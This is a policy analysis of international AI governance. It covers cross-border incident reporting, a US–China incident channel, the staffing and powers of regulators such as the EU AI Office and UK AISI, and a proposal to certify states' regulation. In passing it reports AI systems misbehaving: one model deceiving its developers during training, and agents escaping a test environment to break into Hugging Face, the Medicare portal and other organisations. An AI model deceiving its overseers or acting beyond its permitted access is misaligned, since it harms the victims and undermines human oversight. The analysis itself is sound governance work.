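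The law can punish companies for incidents and still encourage them to report if the offence depends on the precautions a company took, and prosecutors cannot use a report the company filed promptly to prove the offence. The protection should go no further, because a company that escaped all liability by reporting would have less reason to prevent the next incident, and its victims would bear the losses.

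McGregor advises governments to start with security incidents, where they already have routines for sharing information and the politics are easier. Cybersecurity specialists, for example, use the CVE system to give each known software weakness a common number. A scheme for security incidents would have covered the Medicare breach well, but it might not cover a model that deceived its developers during training without breaking into anything. Governments could learn more about catastrophic risk from that kind of failure, so security is a good place to start if the law leaves room to add other kinds of incidents later.

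### The channel between Washington and Beijing

Late notice of an AI incident leads to complaints between allies, but it could have much worse consequences between rivals. If an American company's AI agent broke into a Chinese ministry's network, officials in Beijing would have no quick way to tell whether it was an accident or an attack by the American government, and they might respond as if it were an attack.

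After Donald Trump met Xi Jinping in September 2026, the United States announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue". Axios reported that the next exchange was due by November. China's statement, a day later, referred to a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". These announcements show an agreement and a timetable, but not that the channel was working by December 2026. It would be unwise to count on it before the two governments have at least tested it.

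A useful first message could be as short as "the agent is ours, we did not intend this, and we have stopped it." Governments could send it without a shared definition of an incident or a common database, but they would need officials on both sides who answer at any hour and have the authority to speak. The sender would also need to know what its companies' agents are doing, which OpenAI itself did not know for 54 days.

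The receiving government may also doubt a message saying that an incident was not an attack, since a government that had ordered one would say the same. It needs some way to check the message, such as logs from the company, but neither side will hand over logs that expose its best models or its own weak servers. The channel is therefore more likely to help with small accidents, where believing the other side carries little risk, than in a crisis. Regular use for small accidents might build some of the trust needed in a crisis.

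### Format, store or contact list

Urgent warnings need a contact list more than anything else. Each state and frontier developer would name an office that answers day and night, as states already do for disease outbreaks. Any capable body could keep the list, but only the states and companies can supply the entries and staff the phones. A missing or neglected entry leaves a gap for that country, whatever the others do. A list costs little and needs no agreement on values, so governments have no good reason to wait for a treaty. They should test it with drills, since The Future Society's experts found that many organisations have never tried their response plans.

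Reports to regulators need at least a short set of common fields. The Medicare case suggests including the dates of the event, its discovery and the first notice; the model and version; whether the company had released the model or was using it internally; the countries affected; and whether the danger continues. The field on internal use matters because, as The Future Society observes, dangerous behaviour often appears first in developers' internal systems, which escape external documentation requirements. Countries can add whatever else their own laws require, an approach The Future Society's report calls "interoperability rather than uniformity".

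The completed reports can stay in national databases. Companies will disclose less if they expect every government in the world to read their reports, and governments will not describe weaknesses in their own servers in a database that rivals can read. But a regulator that learns of harm in another country should have to notify that country, within hours if the danger continues. The laws of the EU, California and New York all lack this duty, which could be added without creating a new institution. California could not require OpenAI to follow every foreign government's procedures, but it could forward the reports it already receives.

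Reports can be forwarded only if someone receives them first, so forwarding depends on the states that host developers. If the United States, China, the EU and the United Kingdom all had the rule, it would cover most frontier developers, even if many other countries never passed an incident law.

A common public archive lets researchers search for incidents in one place, but states do not have to build it together. McGregor's database began with one researcher and some help from a non-profit organisation, and people everywhere can use it. Several archives can coexist. The OECD has its own, and The Future Society notes that India has announced a national one. The archives would gain most from common incident numbers, like those used for software weaknesses, so that a researcher who combines three archives counts the Medicare breach once. Governments could improve all of them by releasing the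 facts of old cases after the victims have repaired their systems.

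## National regulatory capacity

A forwarded incident report helps only if the recipient can assess it and order a company to act. This requires regulatory capacity, which consists of staff, expertise, information and legal powers. Such capacity does not fit neatly into the usual categories of goods. An engineer inspecting a model in Brussels cannot train inspectors in Nairobi at the same time, and an order she drafts binds only companies subject to EU law. But if she finds a dangerous fault and the developer repairs it, people are safer wherever the model is used.

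Regulators even compete with each other for such people. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* reports that in 2025 at least two members of the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models, moved to AISI, its British counterpart. Unlike AISI's testing software, which both bodies can run at the same time, an engineer can work for only one of them.

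### Three labels and who pays under each

| Label | Argument for it | Problem with it | Who would pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intermediate global public good | A good regulator in a host state lowers risk everywhere | Staff time is rival and legal powers are national | All states, through a common budget |
| National good with spillovers | The state gets some of the benefit and other states get the rest | Somebody has to estimate the spillover | The state itself, with foreign money for the part that benefits others |
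| Complementary activity | Regulators put shared standards and test methods to use | No guide to how much outsiders should pay | The state if it can afford to, otherwise donors |

National regulatory capacity is not a global public good on the strict definition, though the test methods that some regulators publish are. Calling it one would also give every regulator a claim to international funding, including regulators in rich states and in states with little AI to regulate.

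A hypothetical example shows how the cost of regulatory capacity would be shared if it were treated as a national good with international spillovers. Training a team of inspectors costs 10. The country that employs them gains 6 and the rest of the world gains 8, so the team is worth having, but the country won't pay for it alone. Other countries need to contribute at least 4, and they benefit if they contribute less than 8. If the country's own gain were 12, it would have reason to train the team anyway, and a foreign grant might only replace its own spending, as can happen with grants for disease surveillance.

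Building national regulatory capacity is best described as a "complementary activity" because inspectors and test methods reduce risk more together than separately, as in the three-state example. The spillover calculation can then determine how much outsiders should pay. Using both directs foreign money to places where the danger to others is large and the local budget is small.

### What five governments have

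| Body | Staff | Budget | Access to models | Power to compel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office | Over 140, about 40 of them in the AI safety unit | €46.5 million, a 2025 figure | By legal demand since August 2026 | Fines up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher; can order a model off the market |
| UK AISI | About 250, of whom 90 technical (August 2025) | £66 million for 2025/26, then £60 million a year, plus £120 million announced in October 2026 | By voluntary agreement | None |
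| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Unclear | About $10 million a year | By voluntary agreement | None of its own |
| China AI Safety and Development Association | Spread over existing institutions | Unclear | Unclear | None of its own; other state bodies regulate AI |
| Kenya's member of the institutes' network | Unclear | Unclear | Dependent on partners in the joint tests | Little over foreign developers |

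The AI Office has the strongest formal powers of the five. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes them as a sequence that starts with demanding documents from a developer. If the documents are insufficient, or if its scientific panel warns of a serious risk, the Office can evaluate the model itself or appoint outside experts, and can require access, including to source code. If it finds a breach or a serious risk, it can order the developer to reduce the risk, restrict the model or withdraw it. A company can also offer commitments, which the Commission may make legally binding. The maximum fine for a company the size of Alphabet, Google's parent, would exceed €9 billion.

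The Office sent its first formal requests for information within a month of gaining these powers. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates them to 29 August 2026, and Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August. According to Mondaq, one set covered safety, security, independent evaluation and monitoring models after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. Both sets used the mildest of the Office's powers, so they are evidence that the Office is willing to request information, but not yet that it can examine a frontier model.

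The European Commission's AI Office has few people working on AI safety. Its AI safety unit had over 40, according to the Commission's reply to a member of the European Parliament (Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*). Stan counted 36 in July (*EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, 2026). Days later, WTOP News reported that the Office was adding 38, which would have roughly doubled the unit (*EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking*, 2026). But in October Uuk still cited a figure of about 40 (*The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*, 2026), so either the new staff had not arrived or the 38 were people already in the unit. Christoph mentions a recommendation of at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

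More money would not solve the whole problem. Transformer reports that the EU AI Office can hire only EU citizens, is under pressure to balance 27 nationalities, and takes months to hire someone. Its advertised salaries ran from about $55,000 to $120,000, while technical staff at leading AI companies can earn seven figures. AISI recruits people of nearly every nationality and can pay more than the usual civil service rates.

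The AI Act also leaves a gap, because it generally exempts testing before a model's release. In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for others to download. Uuk notes that the exemption made it unclear whether the Office could do anything about the breach. Some of the most dangerous behaviour may therefore occur before the strongest regulator has authority over it.

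AISI has the opposite problem. In 2025 it employed more than twice as many technical staff as the AI Office's whole safety unit did in 2026, and it has found dozens of vulnerabilities in models before their release. But it cannot compel a company to share a model, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*. If AISI found a serious danger, it could warn ministers and the developer, but it could not stop the model's release.

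DSIT, the British ministry to which AISI belongs, plans to give it £240 million over the four years from 2026/27, or £60 million a year. Mint's *AI oversight*, an opinion piece, can make this funding look larger than it is, because it mentions £240 million that AISI received in 2025 as well as an annual budget of about £66 million. In October 2026, The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reported an extra £120 million, which would raise AISI's planned funding by half if the government spread it over the same four years.

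The American institute's budget is about a ninth of AISI's, according to Mint, but the federal government has influence over the leading developers that no foreign regulator can match. The White House could delay AISI's access to new models just by asking two companies to wait. The government may or may not use this influence to make the developers' models safer.

China also separates expertise from enforcement. Its association draws on existing universities and laboratories, so its staff and budget are hard to compare with AISI's. The power to compel lies with bodies such as the Cyberspace Administration of China, which requires security assessments for many generative AI services before the public can use them. Counting only the institutes would understate China's ability to regulate.

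Kenya, which has no record of running a model in the network's joint tests, has a more basic problem in that it could have trouble enforcing a law like the EU's. American and Chinese developers accept EU supervision because they want to sell in a market of 27 countries, but few would change a model to keep access to Kenya alone.

### Laws in the American states

Without a general federal law, some American states have begun to regulate frontier developers. To enforce reporting duties, California's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation, and New York's law allows up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. These penalties are small for a large developer, so the state laws depend more than the EU's law does on publicity and on companies' wish to avoid a court case.

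Illinois has added an audit requirement that starts in 2028. Audits let a state with few experts use outside ones, but they don't create more experts. Christoph describes the pool of independent evaluators who can assess frontier models as even thinner than the AI Office's staff. If Illinois, Brussels and London all want the same specialists in the same month, two of them will have to wait or accept someone less qualified. Training more evaluators would help all three, and any of them could start alone.

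AI regulation in California is an extreme case of spillovers. Several leading developers have their headquarters there, so a good inspector in Sacramento could reduce the risk to people in Kenya, who pay nothing towards the inspector's salary. Under the principle of fiscal equivalence, the rest of the world would contribute. In practice, California doesn't need outside money, because it is rich and would itself suffer from a catastrophe. Its regulators are more likely to lack legal powers or political support than funding.

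### Whether the weakest regulator sets the risk

Advocates of capacity-building often argue that the world is only as safe as its worst-regulated country. Blomquist and colleagues make this argument about basic safety monitoring. Whether it is correct depends mostly on how easily developers can move to countries with lax regulation and whether people anywhere can misuse AI to cause a catastrophe.

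The evidence so far suggests that frontier development is hard to move between countries. It requires large numbers of specialised chips, which come from a concentrated supply chain. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) quotes a description of computing power as "detectable, excludable, and quantifiable". A developer could register a company in a country with lax regulation within days, but it would still need chips, electricity and staff there, and the states that control the chips could refuse to export them.

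Investment is also concentrated. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) reports that private AI investment in 2022 was about $47 billion in the United States and $13 billion in China, together about 70% of the total for the fifteen largest recipients. These figures are old, and they measure commercial activity rather than danger. But in 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face and the Australian Medicare portal, and Anthropic's models hacked three other organisations during testing. These incidents fit the same pattern, since none of them began in a country with a weak regulator and no developers.

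The evidence on misuse suggests the opposite. Running a model takes far less computing power than creating one, so many more people can do it once they have a copy. Anyone can download open-weight models, and the AI Security Institute found that two recent ones, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as the leading closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier. The gap had been 6 to 10 months through most of 2025.

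If this gap persists, a dangerous hacking skill that first appears in a closed model in January could be in a downloadable one between May and August. That leaves little time to build a regulator, since the AI Office needs several months to hire one person. But the estimate covers only cyber skills, and two models with similar test scores may not be equally useful to a real attacker. Theft could eliminate the gap, and Trager and colleagues think determined states, and perhaps others, can steal advanced models.

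Even with open models, host states have the first chance to prevent harm. Both models in AISI's comparison come from Chinese developers, so Chinese regulators could have examined them before release. Once a model is released, every country has to deal with what its residents do with their copies. Host states therefore need people who can inspect a model and stop its release, while other states mainly need police who can investigate misuse and technicians who can repair weak systems.

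The second kind of capacity mostly protects the country that pays for it. The Straits Times reports that on 22 October 2026, governments and companies around the world shut down websites after AI models found critical flaws in PHP, a widely used programming language. Anyone could use the same repair, but each organisation had to install it on its own servers. In Britain, a central monitoring service has cut the time to fix known weaknesses from 50 days to eight, according to The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us*. That is still a long time if attackers need only ten hours, as Australia's home affairs minister claimed.

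These defences have some spillovers, because criminals can use a hijacked server in one country to attack another. But a country with good defences gains a great deal even if its neighbour has none, so the strict weakest-link rule does not apply. The closest case would be if one person with a downloaded model could start a pandemic. Any country that failed to stop that person would endanger all the others, so it would be in everyone's interest to pay for that country's police and laboratories.

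### Help from outside, and why donors wait

A state with little capacity can receive training or money, borrow staff, or let others do part of the work. Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that ten other countries have set up bodies like AISI, often with British help. Such help takes up some of the donor's experts' time, which is scarcer than money.

Civil aviation offers a more developed example. In 2016, an audit by ICAO, the UN's aviation agency, found a serious safety problem in Kyrgyzstan. Experts from Georgia, Turkey, Ukraine and the United States then went there to train officials, and other officials took donated courses in France, Britain and Singapore. Trager and colleagues cite the case as a success. The audit identified a specific fault, so the donors knew what to teach and could tell when they had finished. AI regulators do not yet have an agreed list of faults to look for.

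Money for AI regulators is much less organised. The fund proposed by the UN High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence is mainly for computing power and other means of using AI, so a country could benefit from it and still have nobody able to inspect a model. Government money already committed includes more than £15 million in grants listed by the AI Security Institute. These grants pay for research into solutions, which may benefit regulators everywhere, but not for inspectors' salaries in poor states. Funding for shared research can therefore grow while the countries meant to apply the results receive nothing.

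Rich states may fail to fund a regulator in a poor country even when each would gain by paying the whole cost alone. Suppose the regulator would cost 8 and each of several rich states would gain 10 from it. Any one of them could pay and have a net gain of 2. But a state gains the full 10 if another pays, so each has a reason to wait. Game theorists call this the volunteer's dilemma.

If the states decide separately and none has a special role, each pays with a probability that makes the others indifferent between paying and waiting. With n states, benefit b and cost c, the chance that nobody pays is

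(c / b)^(n / (n − 1))

The probability of failure is 0.8², or 64%, with two rich states. With ten, it rises to about 78% because each state relies more on the others. Adding donors makes failure more likely, even though they would have more money between them.

These percentages are not forecasts, because real governments can talk to each other. If ten states agreed to share the cost equally, each would pay 0.8 and gain 10. With a fixed scale of contributions, like the one that covered part of the smallpox campaign, states don't have to guess who will go first. One state may also volunteer because it gets something extra. Britain gains influence when foreign institutes learn its methods and adopt its software, which may be partly why it has helped so many of them. But a donor will prefer to help countries whose cooperation it values, and the hazard may be elsewhere.

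### Certifying states instead of companies

Trager and colleagues propose giving states an incentive to build regulatory capacity, rather than relying on generosity. States would create an International AI Organization to set minimum standards for regulating civilian frontier AI and certify the states that met them. The organisation would examine a state's laws and its ability to enforce them, but would normally leave the inspection of companies to national regulators.

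Participating states would enforce certification through trade, by banning imports of products whose supply chains include AI from uncertified states. They could also refuse to export advanced chips to those states. Passing such bans could itself be a condition of certification. The punishment would already be in every member's law, so a government would have to act to avoid enforcing it. Under most treaties, members must instead decide to punish a violator, and each would rather leave that to the others.

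One version of the standards would require states to license models trained with more than 10²⁴ operations, the companies that train them, and large data centres. Scholefield and colleagues note that the EU presumes a systemic risk only above 10²⁵ operations. A lower threshold covers more models but gives inspectors more work, so a country with few inspectors might do better with a higher one.

The organisation would monitor companies for states that cannot afford their own regulator. Its experts would do the technical work, and the home state would keep the power to impose penalties. One team could serve several small states, saving each the cost of building an agency and keeping it up to date. This monitoring would be a shared input to national regulation, closer to a club good than a public good because inspectors' time is limited.

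The precedents come from aviation, shipping and finance. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) audits states' oversight of their airlines and publishes the results. If the US Federal Aviation Administration finds that a country falls short of ICAO's standards, it can ban that country's airlines from the United States. Ports can turn away or detain ships from states that break international shipping rules. The Financial Action Task Force assesses national controls on money laundering and publicly lists countries with weak controls.

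Trager and colleagues report that 76% of countries complied with the Task Force's recommendations in 2022, up from 36% in 2012. They also count 41 civil aviation accidents in 1944, when states founded ICAO, and 23 in 2019, despite an enormous increase in passengers. The compliance figures are better evidence for the plan, because they measure what states did. The fall in accidents cannot be credited to ICAO alone, because aircraft have also improved greatly since 1944. Compliance may still not reduce money laundering, whose extent is hard to measure.

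#### Which states the threat would move

In a hypothetical example, a state gains 5 by regulating its developers loosely and earns 20 from selling AI products abroad. If certified states ban AI imports from uncertified ones, the state has reason to comply when they buy more than 25% of its exports. If they buy 45%, staying uncertified would lose it 9, so it complies. But if a member that buys 25% leaves and lifts its ban, the loss falls to 4 and the state may leave as well, which weakens the threat to others. Trager and colleagues warn that the departure of a few key markets could set off such a cascade.

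A state that sells mostly at home is harder to influence through trade. If its exports were worth only 10, certified states would have to buy more than half of them for the pressure to work. The United States and China both have large domestic markets, so trade pressure is weakest against the two states whose regulation matters most. The plan would work better as a way for these two states to hold other countries to rules that both had already accepted.

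#### Sovereignty, exclusion and secrets

Certification raises concerns about sovereignty because an outside body would judge a country's laws. The plan reduces these concerns by letting each state choose how to meet the standards. Trager and colleagues expect controversy if a state insists on inspecting foreign companies directly, because it would be applying its own law abroad. Control of the organisation is also contentious. They suggest reserving board seats for the states with the most advanced AI industries, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does for nuclear technology, while still giving other states a say. The leading states might not join without such seats, but others could reasonably suspect them of writing rules to protect their own companies.

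Exclusion is a more serious problem for poor states. A country could lose access to chips because it lacked the staff to pass an audit, even if it had no frontier developers and endangered nobody. The monitoring service would help only if somebody paid for it, which is again a volunteer's dilemma. A fairer scheme would match the requirements to the hazard, so that a state without frontier developers or large data centres would have little to prove. States with more to prove but little money should get help before they face a ban.

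A narrow scheme would also be easier to defend under trade law. Trager and colleagues think the bans could be legal under existing exceptions for safety and security. But a tribunal might ask how important the aim was, how much the ban contributed to it and how far it restricted trade. A ban on imports from a country that posed almost no danger would be hard to justify because it would contribute little to the aim.

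Enforcement would be harder than in aviation. Airport officials can see which country's airline is landing, but a customs officer cannot tell from a pump or a medicine which AI system helped design it. The proposal concedes that software is harder to control than physical goods. Controls on chips look more practical, though they would not stop people from using a model they had already downloaded.

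Leaving inspection to national regulators protects companies' secrets, which is one of the plan's main advantages over an international inspectorate. The protection is incomplete, because the people who write the standards need to know what the newest models can do. Trager and colleagues recommend confidential briefings to a few trusted staff, as with intelligence about nuclear programmes, but expect states to withhold some useful information anyway.

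Scholefield and colleagues propose a treaty under which an international network of existing AI safety institutes would oversee audits of the most powerful models and could pause development if the risks were unacceptable. AISI cannot order a pause even in Britain, so governments would first have to pass laws giving their institutes much stronger powers. Certification, by contrast, could begin with whatever regulator each state already has.

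Neither plan has the support it needs. By October 2026, Finland, Norway and 20 other countries had called for an international body to monitor AI safety. Uuk reports that the EU backed the initiative while the United States continued to resist international regulation. Trager and colleagues suggest that a small group could begin and admit others later. Without the United States, the group could agree on standards and share inspectors, but it would have trouble restricting trade in AI products and chips that come largely from American companies.
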